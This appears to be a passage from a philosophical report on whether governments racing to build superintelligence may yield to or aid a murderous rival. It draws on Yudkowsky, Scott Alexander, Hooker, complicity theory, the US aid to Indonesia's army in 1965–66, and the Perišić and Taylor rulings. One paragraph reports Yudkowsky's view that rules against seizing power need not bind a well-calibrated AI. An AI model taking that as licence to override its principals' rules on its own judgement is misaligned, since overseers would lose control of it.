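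A proportional threshold works better, because an atrocity ruler could also have an astronomical number of victims. Suppose the ruler would inflict something as bad as death on a fraction f of everyone who ever lives under that rule. Yielding reduces the chance of extinction by 0.20 and raises the chance of such a ruler by 0.38. If V lives are at stake in both cases and k is the required ratio of expected lives saved to expected victims, the test is 0.20 × V ≥ k × 0.38 × f × V. V cancels, so if k is 50, the officials may yield only if f is below about 1%, whether the future holds eight billion people or 10²⁴. If k is five, which might be more appropriate for helping a killer than for killing, the limit on f is about 10%.

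A threshold set as a ratio of lives saved to victims is the most promising version for a defender of the prohibition, because very large numbers can't defeat it by their size alone. It works only against a ruler who keeps committing atrocities for as long as the regime lasts. If the ruler killed 10 million people on taking power and then governed tolerably for a million years, the number of victims would stay at 10 million while the lives saved kept growing, and no finite ratio would be high enough to rule out helping.

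## The case for the prohibition as a rule with good effects

A threshold helps only officials who can tell whether they have reached it. If they tend to exaggerate the danger they face, or to underestimate what a murderer will do with their help, they will break the prohibition too often, even with a well-chosen threshold. So people who care only about results may still want to keep the prohibition, because they expect the search for exceptions to do more harm than it prevents. They can also argue that a widely known rule lets people who disagree act together, and that it makes atrocity a less effective way to gain power.

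On this view, helping a murderer is wrong only because of the effects of letting people do it. A defender therefore has to show that the rule has better effects than case-by-case judgement, even though keeping it might lead to extinction.

### Why people misjudge exceptions

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave an evolutionary reason to distrust exceptions. Revolutionaries often sincerely believe they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and then become corrupt themselves. Yudkowsky thought humans evolved this pattern because ancestors who followed it left more descendants. If so, people are "running on corrupted hardware", and someone's feeling that seizing power would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would.

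He proposed the odd-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He chose "would benefit" over "seems to benefit" because people would otherwise reply that in their case, seizing power really would benefit the tribe.

Philosophers' hypotheticals usually stipulate that the agent knows exactly what will happen. Yudkowsky considered replying that no human being can be in that position, but he called this a dodge because real institutions have to make similar trade-offs. Every legal system, for example, jails some innocent people to catch the guilty. He kept the prohibitions for human beings but would not require them of an AI system that made well-calibrated estimates and was not prone to being corrupted by power. One commenter compared this to the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that ordinary people should mostly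 follow rules, and that only an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no biases could safely calculate consequences every time.

Yudkowsky also described creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much their self-interested acts harm others. They would need a rule to act anyway, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The right rule therefore depends on which way people tend to err.

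This makes the argument awkward for a defender of the prohibition. Officials who race to build superintelligence are trying to put their own side in charge of the world, so if people are too ready to believe that they should hold power, the bias favours racing over yielding. Yudkowsky's argument supports the prohibition better when the helpers have something to gain, as with a chip company that wants to sell to a regime, a diplomat who wants an ally or an engineer who has been offered a well-paid job.

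Scott Alexander gives a version that doesn't rely on evolution. In *What Deontological Bars?*, he asks why nobody should assassinate a very bad elected leader whose policies will kill thousands. One reason is that the assassin may be wrong, and the killing may lead to chaos or tyranny. Even an assassin who is a brilliant forecaster should notice that far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are. This is the "outside view", which means judging your own case by how often people in similar positions turn out to be right. Some gun owner always thinks the current leader is a disaster, so the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refuse to assassinate leaders, including the few who are right.

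Suppose that governments consider helping mass murderers 1,000 times, and that helping is the better choice in 20 of those cases. If officials judge each case correctly 90% of the time, they will help in 18 of the 20 cases where they should and in 98 of the 980 where they shouldn't. So although the officials are fairly reliable, 98 of their 116 decisions to help are mistakes.

A ban would prevent all 98 mistakes, but also 18 good decisions. It is worthwhile unless missing a good decision does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as making a mistake. Someone who thinks one of the 18 would prevent human extinction will reject the ban, unless some of the mistakes would be comparably bad, for instance by installing a permanent tyranny. Unreliable judgement is a very good reason for a ban in ordinary foreign policy, but a much less certain one when refusing might kill everyone.

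### Indonesia in 1965–66

US officials made this kind of decision in Indonesia. On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of Indonesian officers and a few leaders of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) killed six senior generals in an attempt to purge the army. The army quickly defeated them and then set out to destroy the whole party. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017), the army and its paramilitary allies killed up to 500,000 alleged communists by March 1966 and imprisoned up to a million more. General Suharto then replaced President Sukarno and ruled for 32 years.

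The PKI had about three million members, more than any other communist party outside the Soviet Union and China, and Sukarno treated it as an ally. The United States had sent its first combat troops to Vietnam that March. Officials in Washington saw the failed purge as a major opportunity to crush the party, according to Monthly Review. They had also helped bring on the crisis through earlier covert operations meant to provoke a clash between the army and the PKI.

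In the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (9 November 1965), officials weighed the army's requests for secret aid. They admitted that they would be helping a group that was not a legal government and might not last, and that the army might lose control of any weapons it received. But they thought there was a greater risk that, without aid, the army would lose political ground and the United States would lose "a unique opportunity to ensure a better future for U.S. interests". They advised against being "too cynical" about the army's motives. The only civilians they worried about were anti-communists whom the army had failed to protect. The declassified text does not discuss how many communists the army was killing.

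The aid was small. By 12 November US officials had promised the army medical supplies worth $100,000 and were considering communications equipment worth another $50,000, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand to the Department of State*. The army wanted about a dozen portable radios for Suharto, other senior officers and units such as the para-commandos. It also wanted a voice network linking Jakarta to the regional commands. The para-commandos were leading the attack on the party in Central Java. In December they moved to Bali, where an estimated 80,000 people died in the killings.

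The same month, the US ambassador, Marshall Green, supported a payment of 50 million rupiahs to Kap-Gestapu, an army-inspired civilian group. Green wrote in *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State* (1965) that the group was "still carrying burden of current repressive efforts targeted against PKI". He expected it to continue with or without the money, but thought that the money would help and that nobody was likely to find out. The United States also gave the army lists of communist officials, according to Varagur's *Declassified files outline US support for 1965 Indonesia massacre*, and arms, according to the National Security Archive.

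American officials knew that the army was killing people. In October an Indonesian official told embassy staff that it "had already executed many communists". NPR's *Declassified Files Lay Bare U.S. Knowledge of Mass Murders in Indonesia* (2017) dates the start of US support to late that month, while Washington kept quiet in public. In November a consular officer relayed a missionary's report of 15,000 deaths in Tulungagung, in East Java. By the end of the year the embassy estimated at least 100,000 deaths nationwide. In one weekly summary, embassy staff wrote that many provinces short of food and housing for prisoners "appear to be successfully meeting this problem by executing their PKI prisoners".

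No one knows exactly how many people died. Varagur gives a range of 500,000 to one million. Embassy staff admitted they couldn't tell whether the total was closer to 100,000 or a million, but thought it wiser to use the lower figure, especially with journalists, according to a document that Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2001) printed in German. The CIA called the killings "one of the worst mass murders of the twentieth century", according to *The United States and the Overthrow of Sukarno, 1965-1967* (1985).

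The officials had reasons to fear communist rule. Stalin and Mao had already caused tens of millions of deaths, and in 1975 the Khmer Rouge took over Cambodia and went on to kill well over a million people. Nobody can know what the PKI would have done in power. But the case for an emergency in late 1965 looks weak in hindsight, and some of its weaknesses were visible at the time. Green thought it "improbable" that the communist trade union federation had known about the plot. An Australian journalist found party members in Central Java confused and apparently without warning of it. In 1966 Green told Washington that the embassy did not think China had been a primary factor, although the army's newspaper claimed that Mao had planned the plot.

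The CIA's forecast was also wrong. Its officials thought a "lingering insurgency" very likely, but the PKI barely fought back, and the army destroyed its last important base in 1968. Communists won in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975, and no other country in Southeast Asia followed. This may be partly because the PKI no longer existed, as a defender of the aid could argue, but that doesn't show that the army needed American radios and money to destroy the party, let alone that it needed to kill hundreds of thousands of people.

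Helping Suharto had later effects that nobody weighed in 1965. His government presided over three decades of rapid economic growth. It also invaded East Timor in 1975, and the conflict there killed at least 100,000 people, most of them through hunger and disease.

Indonesia illustrates the outside view well. The officials were experienced and well informed, they believed they faced an exceptional threat, and they left the victims out of their calculation. Because they acted in secret, hardly anyone outside the government could challenge their judgement. Still, we can't infer from one bad decision how often such decisions go wrong, and most people think the Allies were right to help Stalin against Hitler. The Indonesian aid was also an easy case for a rule. Green expected the repression to continue without American money, so the United States would have lost little by refusing except some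 goodwill with the army. The rule is much harder to defend when refusing means losing a great deal.

### Finding a rule that people can share

A rule that protects people from their own bad judgement has to be clear enough to follow and produce sensible results when other people break it. Scott Alexander tried to write a general test for deontological bars and revised it each time he found a case where it gave the wrong result.

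He began with Kant's idea that people should act as if their maxim would become a general law. This explains the ban on assassination, because if everyone killed the leaders they disapproved of, the country would collapse or turn into a security state. But it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because there would be no more wars if every country did so, even though the result would be disastrous if Ukraine did it alone.

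Alexander's next version was "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". Under this rule, Ukraine can keep its army because no norm of disarmament exists, but in a world without armies, the first country to build one would be doing wrong. It is hard to decide when a norm has stopped functioning. Alexander did not think that several attempts to assassinate President Trump had ended the norm against assassination, but someone looking for an excuse might conclude that they had.

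He gave up this version because of a case involving misinformation. Suppose he exaggerated a very effective charity's benefits on his blog so that readers would donate. People online clearly don't generally observe a norm against mild exaggeration, so he would not be the first to break one. He still thought he shouldn't do it.

The best version Alexander could come up with forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that "you'd be playing cooperate while your enemy plays defect". This lets Ukraine stay armed, because its armed enemies would take advantage if it disarmed. It doesn't let the blogger exaggerate, because other bloggers' exaggerations are not aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. Alexander saw that this could also become a matter of degree. He thought that honest bloggers losing 10% of their subscribers to dishonest ones wouldn't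 justify lying, but he couldn't say what percentage would, or whether any would.

This last version seems to permit someone to become a camp guard if they would be only 90% as brutal as the others, which many people find appalling. The new guard wouldn't be breaking a functioning norm, because the camp already has plenty of guards, and wouldn't be taking advantage of anyone who had held back. Alexander thought that refusing the job would require acting as if everyone else would refuse too, while knowing that they won't. But a country that reasoned this way would have to disarm, and he left the problem unsolved.

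The guard and Ukraine differ in what happens when someone follows the rule alone. If one person turns down the guard's job, a slightly more brutal guard takes it, and the prisoners are a little worse off. But if enough people turn it down, the camp can't operate, so each person who refuses risks a small loss for a chance of contributing to a large gain. A country that disarms alone may lose everything. Helping a murderer to power is an act like the guard's, but if refusing might lead to extinction, the possible loss from refusing alone is more like Ukraine's.

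The prohibition also does unevenly on Alexander's tests. It does very well on the first, because few mass murderers could gain or keep power if nobody helped them. It does badly on the second, because governments have armed, financed and traded with mass murderers so often that it is hard to call the norm functional. On the third, officials could claim an exception whenever a rival state was about to win a murderer's favour by helping him, and this excuse becomes easier to make as he gains supporters.

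The prohibition could still be useful to people who disagree about how a murderer would govern. As a commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* argued, a rule can coordinate such people only if it binds even those who think it gives the wrong answer. Groups can adopt different versions of a rule, and someone who stops believing in one version leaves the group that follows it. Another commenter thought that "thou shalt not kill" was strong because it was short, and that a heavily qualified version would be almost worthless for holding a community together.

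Suppose any one of ten governments could give a murderer enough help to take over the world, and each separately estimates the value of a future under that ruler. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to help, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic government decides for everybody, and it is also the one most likely to have overestimated the ruler. The governments can remove the problem by agreeing that none will help without the others' consent, and a government can sign that agreement whether it thinks such a future would be wonderful or worse than extinction.

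The curse also applies to refusals. If preventing extinction required all ten governments to cooperate with a careful but murderous regime, one mistaken refusal would be enough to cause extinction. A rule requiring joint decisions handles both situations better than a simple ban on helping.

### Hooker's rule and the disaster clause

Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism answers the problem of acting as if everyone will comply. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation (he suggests 90% as a working figure) accepted it. Since some people won't accept the code, it needs rules for dealing with them, including rules that permit self-defence, so Ukraine can keep its army. The guard must still turn down the job, because a code that let people work in death camps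 whenever they expected to be slightly kinder than their colleagues would keep the camps staffed.

Hooker also considers how hard rules are to teach. A code with thousands of exceptions might give the best answer in every case if people applied it perfectly, but it would take enormous effort to learn, and people could not rely on one another to follow it. Hooker uses this point to avoid the objection that rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act by its results. A ban on helping mass murderers is easy to teach, and most people already accept something like it.

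But Hooker's code also includes a rule telling people to prevent disasters, and this rule can override the others. Without it, someone might have to keep a promise even if breaking it would save a city from burning. Human extinction is as clear a disaster as there could be, so under Hooker's theory the prohibition seems to give way in exactly the case where people disagree about it.

A defender can partly answer this by pointing out that rule by a mass murderer is also a disaster, so the clause doesn't automatically require officials to yield. But officials would have to compare the two disasters, which again means relying on their own unreliable judgement to estimate the probabilities and the value of a future under the ruler. The Americans who paid for repression in Indonesia thought they were preventing a disaster, and a clause that any frightened official can invoke would not have stopped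 them.

A rule consequentialist could respond by limiting who may use the clause. It might apply only after officials have published their evidence and people with nothing to gain from the deal have agreed that the danger is real. Green's payment to Kap-Gestapu would have failed both conditions, while open military aid to Stalin in 1941 would have had a better chance of meeting them. But meeting them takes time, which in a real emergency could mean refusing help until it was too late.

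### Refusal as a deterrent

Expectations about whether others will yield also affect who tries to take power. Suppose a would-be ruler gains 10 by seizing power if others yield, loses 10 if they resist, and gets 2 by abstaining. If the chance that others yield is p, an attempt is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is more than 2 only if p is greater than 0.6. Opponents can therefore deter the attempt by lowering the apparent chance of yielding from 0.7 to 0.5, without convincing anyone that they will certainly resist.

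The result depends heavily on what the would-be ruler stands to win or lose:

| Would-be ruler | Others yield | Others don't yield | Abstaining | Seizes power if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | −10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Others refuse to help but don't resist | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Fanatic who values victory very highly | 100 | −10 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Faces punishment for past massacres after abstaining | 10 | −10 | −8 | 0.10 |

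The prohibition requires people only to withhold their help, which hurts the ruler less than active resistance does. On these numbers, it deters an attempt only if the ruler thinks the chance that people will give in is at most one in five. Rulers who have already committed massacres may be even harder to deter, since they have little to look forward to if they give up. The rule may do more good earlier, because if everyone knows that mass murder disqualifies a leader from outside help, ambitious people who expect to need that help have a reason not to commit mass murder.

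Deterrence sometimes fails, and then somebody has to decide whether to carry out the threat. Suppose that a world in which nobody seizes power is worth 1, one in which people yield to whoever seizes it is worth 0.5, and one in which they resist is worth 0.2 on average, because resistance might end in extinction. If people are known to yield, there is a 50% chance that someone seizes power, and the expected value is 0.75. If they are known to resist, the chance falls to 10% and the expected value rises to 0.92. The threat is therefore worth making, even though carrying it out after someone has seized power means choosing 0.2 over 0.5.

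People who care only about results will be tempted to back down at that point. A ruler who understands this won't believe their threat, so it loses its effect. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem. Governments can try to bind themselves with treaties, or give the decision to people who would refuse to yield on principle. A consequentialist may therefore have good reason to want absolutists in office, while hoping they are never tested.

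In the example, the threat is also worth making only if the chance that someone seizes power despite it is below about 31%. Officials can't measure that chance through repeated trials, and they would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to the threat.

Oliver Habryka leaves open a threat of this kind in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a commitment to "blow it all up" rather than let certain people have the future. He doesn't want to reward "whoever races the fastest", because that would encourage arms races and give people a reason to endanger humanity. The threat would therefore apply only to people who "meaningfully made doom more likely" in seizing the future. Otherwise, if bad people end up in charge through nobody's particular fault, he would accept them over a much greater risk of an empty future.

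This supports the prohibition less than it might seem to, because Habryka's exception depends on how someone gained power, while the prohibition depends on whether that person is responsible for atrocities. His exception would not cover a mass murderer who developed superintelligence cautiously, but it could cover an elected government that raced recklessly. In the earlier example of racing and yielding, where racing triples the risk of extinction and the murderous rival is the more careful developer, Habryka's commitment would be aimed at the officials who race to keep the murderers out of power.

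Someone could combine the two rules by refusing to help either mass murderers or people who raise the risk of extinction in order to win. This would also fix part of Hooker's disaster clause, because nobody could demand help by citing a danger they had created. In the racing example, the combined rule would forbid helping either side. The officials would have to seek an agreement to slow down together, and if they couldn't get one, the rule would offer no guidance on how to survive.

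## What counts as empowering, and who counts as a mass murderer

People who accept the prohibition can still disagree about most actual cases. Selling wheat to a dictator helps him a little, and in a sense, so does not invading his country. Many governments have killed large numbers of innocent people at some point, or paid others to do it. A rule that covered all these cases would forbid most foreign policy, but a rule could also be so narrow that it never applied to the choice between racing and slowing down.

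### From installing a ruler to leaving one alone

Officials who face a murderous rival could help it in several ways, listed here roughly from the most direct to the least:

- Install the ruler: hand over a working superintelligence, which gives the ruler control of the world.
- Arm the ruler: send computer chips, research or engineers.
- Trade with the ruler: buy and sell ordinary goods, which leaves the regime with more money for everything else.
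- Bargain with the ruler: offer recognition, security or a share of power in return for more caution.
- Decline to stop the ruler: slow down their own work, or stay out of the contest, while the rival continues.

The order is only rough, since a treaty guaranteeing the ruler half the world forever would help the regime far more than one shipment of chips. Nearly everyone who accepts the prohibition thinks it forbids putting a murderer in power, but the current argument about AI is mostly about declining to stop one.

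### Doing, enabling and allowing

Philippa Foot distinguished four ways a person can be involved in a sequence of events that leads to harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, someone can initiate the sequence, sustain it when it would have stopped, enable it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, or forbear to prevent it by failing to stop it. She counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. In her view, doing harm usually takes more to justify because people's rights against interference are stronger than their rights to be helped.

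A government sustains the danger if it uses money and chips to keep a failing regime's laboratory open. If it slows its own work, it either chooses not to prevent the rival's victory or, if its lead was holding the rival back, removes a barrier to that victory. Foot counts both choosing not to prevent harm and removing a barrier to it as ways of allowing harm.

But removing a barrier sometimes looks like killing. In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy pulls the net away. In another, someone phones an accountant to cancel a payment that would have saved the lives of people in a poor village. The enemy kills the man, while the caller only lets the villagers die. McMahan explains the difference by arguing that withdrawing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if you provided it yourself and it either needs your continued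 effort or has not yet started to work.

A country's lead in AI passes this test if the country built the lead itself, since the lead lasts only while the country's researchers keep working. The case is less clear if allies supplied the money and the chip-making machines, because one government would be withdrawing protection that several had provided.

Frances Kamm points out that a person you let die loses only the life they would have had with your help. Similarly, if the rival can build superintelligence alone, the people it would rule lose only the protection that the other country was giving them. But if the rival could never have succeeded without the other country's research, those people lose safety they had without that country's help, and giving the research is much closer to doing harm.

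Warren Quinn draws a finer distinction between reasons for slowing down. He normally asks whether someone's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. But suppose you are on a train to rescue some drowning people and see a person tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want it to take you to the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting for you. If you had some other reason for not stopping it, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only be letting the person die.

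Officials who slow down because their own system is dangerous, and who would be glad if the rival stopped too, resemble the passenger with some other reason. Officials who slow down so that a more careful rival will finish first are relying on the rival as the rescuer relies on the train. On Quinn's view, then, whether a government does harm by closing its laboratories can depend on why it closes them. In the worked example, yielding was attractive because the rival was more careful, so Quinn's view counts against it.

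Some philosophers distinguish enabling harm, by removing a barrier to it, from both doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. On their view, a country that gives up a lead needs a better reason than one that never had a lead, but a large reduction in the risk of extinction is a very good reason.

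A chip company that helps a regime can't excuse itself just by saying, as people who help regimes often do, that someone else would have done it anyway, even if its competitors would have. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and the fact that Hans would have replaced him doesn't make his act less wrong. The company's case differs from Franz's because the company only contributes to what the regime does, and how much difference a contribution makes may matter.

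A country's history can also strengthen its duty to act. Suppose someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it that afternoon. The philosopher Hanna thinks the poisoner should give the warning even if that means leaving five strangers to drown. But the poisoner may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A government that has spent years selling chips to the rival is in the poisoner's position. It has more reason than other governments to stop the rival, but racing at a 30% risk of killing everyone looks more like driving over an innocent person than like giving a warning.

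### What the helper intends

Whether someone intends a harm is separate from whether they cause it or allow it. A driver can kill a pedestrian by accident, and an heir can deliberately let a child drown to get the inheritance. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm intended as a goal or a means is harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen.

Officials who yield can say that they foresee the ruler's murders without intending them, but they can't so easily say this about the ruler's power. If they yield because the rival's laboratory is safer, they need the rival to win, since its victory is how they plan to prevent extinction. They therefore intend to help a murderer gain control, which the prohibition forbids, whatever they hope the ruler will do afterwards. Officials who slow down to repair their own system don't need the rival to win, and their plan works better if the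 rival fails.

If the government owns the rival's laboratory, the officials can't convincingly claim that they intend only for its careful engineers to build the system, and merely foresee that the government will control it. Philosophers have long had trouble with intentions described this finely. The officials' claim is similar to that of a bomber imagined by Jonathan Bennett, who says he doesn't need civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war is over.

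Intentions are easy to lie about, but this one can be tested in practice. If the rival offered to stop as well, officials who wanted only to make their own work safe would accept at once, while those who wanted the rival to win would have to refuse, or at least hesitate.

### Theories of complicity

Foot's and Quinn's cases mostly involve one person harming another directly, whereas a ruler's helpers harm people through the ruler's choices. Theories of complicity deal with this kind of harm.

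According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally participate in a group's wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Even if the engineer dislikes this, continuing to work with the company makes them complicit. In another, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does university research on a technology that the US Defense Department is funding and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes no sense apart from the project it serves.

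This solves a problem for the threshold view, on which an engineer who reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten billion seems too unimportant for any moral limit to apply. For Kutz, an engineer who joins a murderous government's laboratory shares responsibility for what the laboratory is for, however small the engineer's part. The excuse "I only work on safety" is no better than Miriam's if the government wants a safe system to dominate everyone else. But Kutz's principle gives little reason to object to foreign officials who slow down, because they have not joined the regime's project.

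Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam can't sustain her excuse given what she does, but some people deceive themselves well enough to sustain almost any excuse. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether someone's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines it. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised murders. Morgen could see himself as a defender of justice, but his office was part of an organisation that carried out mass murder as policy. A safety inspector in a murderous regime's AI laboratory might have the same difficulty.

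In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, which must be at least potentially causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no effect, such as someone who pardons a crime that is wholly in the past, are not complicit.

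Lepora and Goodin also give a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether helpers act voluntarily, know they are contributing, and know that what they contribute to is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how essential the help is, how close it is to the wrong in the causal chain, when it happens, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much the helper plans the wrong or goes along with someone else's plan. Shared purpose is how much the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

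Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the ruler's crimes have a badness of 1. These invented scores show how the formula works:

| Helper | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who send vital research to prevent extinction | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A company selling chips that the regime could easily replace | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| An admirer who gives the regime a little money | 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
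| An engineer whom the regime forces to work | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The chip company receives little blame because Lepora and Goodin, unlike Kutz, consider how much difference the help makes. The admirer's score shows a flaw in the formula. Its second half omits badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already accounts for badness. The factors are more useful than the arithmetic. Reversibility, for example, explains why handing over a superintelligence is so much worse than selling wheat, which a government can stop doing next year.

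A high score also doesn't mean the help is wrong overall. According to a review of their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be the best choice in a bad situation. Their example is Oskar Schindler, who socialised with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting his Jewish workers. They set a low bar for complicity because they want people to notice that they have "a case to answer" before they are too deeply involved to stop.

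After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, many of the perpetrators fled across the border and took control of refugee camps. Lepora and Goodin's *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) examines how far aid organisations were complicit when the perpetrators used refugees as human shields. Food for the refugees also fed the killers and helped them keep power in the camps. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in late 1994, while other agencies stayed because people would have died without them. An absolute ban on strengthening mass murderers would have required every agency to leave.

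### What courts require

International courts have also had to decide how close the link between a helper and an atrocity must be, and in 2013 two of them disagreed. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav Army's general staff, had sent soldiers, weapons and supplies to the Bosnian Serb army. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but its appeals chamber acquitted him in February 2013. Just Security's *The Charles Taylor Appeal & The Scope of Accomplice Liability* explains that the appeal judges required proof that he had specifically directed the aid towards crimes. Knowing about the crimes was not enough to make him guilty. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing atrocities, and general military aid could serve either purpose.

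That September, appeal judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Trial judges had found him guilty of giving two rebel groups in Sierra Leone arms, money and moral support, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Charles Ghankay Taylor*. The rebels had a strategy of terrorising civilians through murder, rape and forced labour, and Taylor knew about it from daily briefings. The appeal judges held that a helper is guilty if the help has a substantial effect on the crimes and the helper knows that it is substantially likely to. The prosecution did not have to show that Taylor wanted the crimes, that they depended on his help, or that he had directed his help towards them.

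Lawyers disagreed about who was right. Fielding (2013) argued that people had misunderstood the Perišić ruling and that it required only a culpable connection between the helper and the crimes. Opinio Juris' *The SCSL's Incoherent — and Selective — Analysis of Custom* (2013) called the Taylor judges' treatment of earlier law shoddy. In January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and others, a differently composed appeals chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal rejected the requirement of specific direction.

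The Perišić judges reasonably worried that any official who arms an ally might become a criminal when the ally's soldiers commit crimes. The Taylor judges answered that an isolated crime differs from a campaign against civilians. Allied aid to Stalin shows how much the choice of standard matters. In February 1944 the Soviet police used American trucks to deport about half a million Chechens and Ingush. The Perišić standard would clear the American officials who supplied the trucks, because they meant the trucks for the war against Germany. Under the Taylor standard, much would depend on whether they knew such a use was substantially likely.

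In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled on whether Serbia had been complicit in genocide. Bosnia had sued Serbia over the war of the 1990s, including the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys. The court had little doubt that the killers had used resources from Belgrade's general programme of aid. But it did not find Serbia complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade's leaders supplied this aid while clearly aware that genocide was under way or about to begin.

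The court did find that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide. A state has this duty once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk, and the more influence it has over the killers, the more it must do. It can't excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. The court also said that complicity requires an act of help, whereas a state can break the duty to prevent by doing nothing.

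| Standard | What the helper does | What the helper knows or wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perišić appeal, 2013 | Directs aid specifically towards crimes | Knows that it assists them |
| Taylor appeal, 2013 | Gives aid with a substantial effect on crimes | Knows that this is substantially likely |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court | Assists a crime | Acts for the purpose of making it easier |
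| Complicity in genocide, 2007 | Takes positive steps to help | At least knows of the killers' genocidal intent |
| Duty to prevent genocide, 2007 | Fails to use the means available | Knows, or should know, of a serious risk |

These standards concern help with particular crimes, but a government could help a murderer conquer the world without assisting any crime that it could identify in advance. The Taylor standard is still a good model for the prohibition on empowering mass murderers, because it covers helpers who know what they are contributing to and wish it would not happen.

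### Slowing down while a rival continues

On nearly all of these tests, a country that slows its own work to make it safer does not empower the rival. It withdraws protection that it was itself providing and that required its continued effort. It doesn't intend the rival to win, hasn't joined the rival's project, and gives no aid that a court would recognise. So the prohibition does not forbid slowing down for safety, even if a murderer is then more likely to win.

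There are exceptions. Officials who slow down so that the rival wins are much closer to empowering it, and if they also send it research, they are plainly empowering it. A government may owe more to allies who gave up their own weapons because it promised to protect them, and more to everyone if it armed the rival.

People who object to slowing down could rely instead on a duty to protect others from murderers. This duty is real, but it has limits that the prohibition lacks. The International Court of Justice requires states to use the means reasonably available to them, and a course with a 30% chance of killing everyone is hard to call reasonable. If a rival's spies can steal the finished system, racing may also help the rival more than slowing down would.

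This removes much of the conflict in the example at the start of this report, where officials slow down and the rival only gains time. The conflict remains in the version where the officials hand over their research, and in any agreement that gives a murderer lasting power in exchange for caution.

### Whose beliefs decide

In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander tentatively concluded that neither the people working with AI companies nor the people campaigning for a pause were breaking a deontological bar. TFD's May 2026 reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, argued that the answer depends on what those people believe. TFD pointed out that nobody would object to supporting a company that used AI to help cute puppies. Supporting a leading AI company looks forbidden only to people who think it may well cause a catastrophe. TFD thought it a mistake to accuse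 someone of breaking a rule on the basis of beliefs they don't hold, and better to say that they are wrong about the facts.

As TFD meant the rule, a supporter who expects a company to cause great harm breaks it even if they think their support is justified. TFD compared it to a rule that guests shouldn't intentionally destroy the host's things, which a guest breaks by smashing a glass on purpose but not by dropping one by accident.

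A commenter admired the brevity of "thou shalt not kill". TFD answered that nobody really follows it as written, since people drive cars and use products that sometimes cause deaths, and that they instead follow a rule against murder, which already includes intention. The commenter agreed that the qualified rule was better, but said this was because it was no longer a deontological bar. TFD disagreed, arguing that a rule can be absolute about murder even if "murder" takes several clauses to define.

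TFD is right that a strict rule can refer to the actor's state of mind. But if sincere ignorance were always a defence, officials would have a reason not to read reports about a regime they wanted to help. Courts avoid this by inferring knowledge from the circumstances. Taylor could hardly deny knowing about crimes that the UN Security Council had condemned. Lepora and Goodin likewise include people who should have known they were contributing to a wrong.

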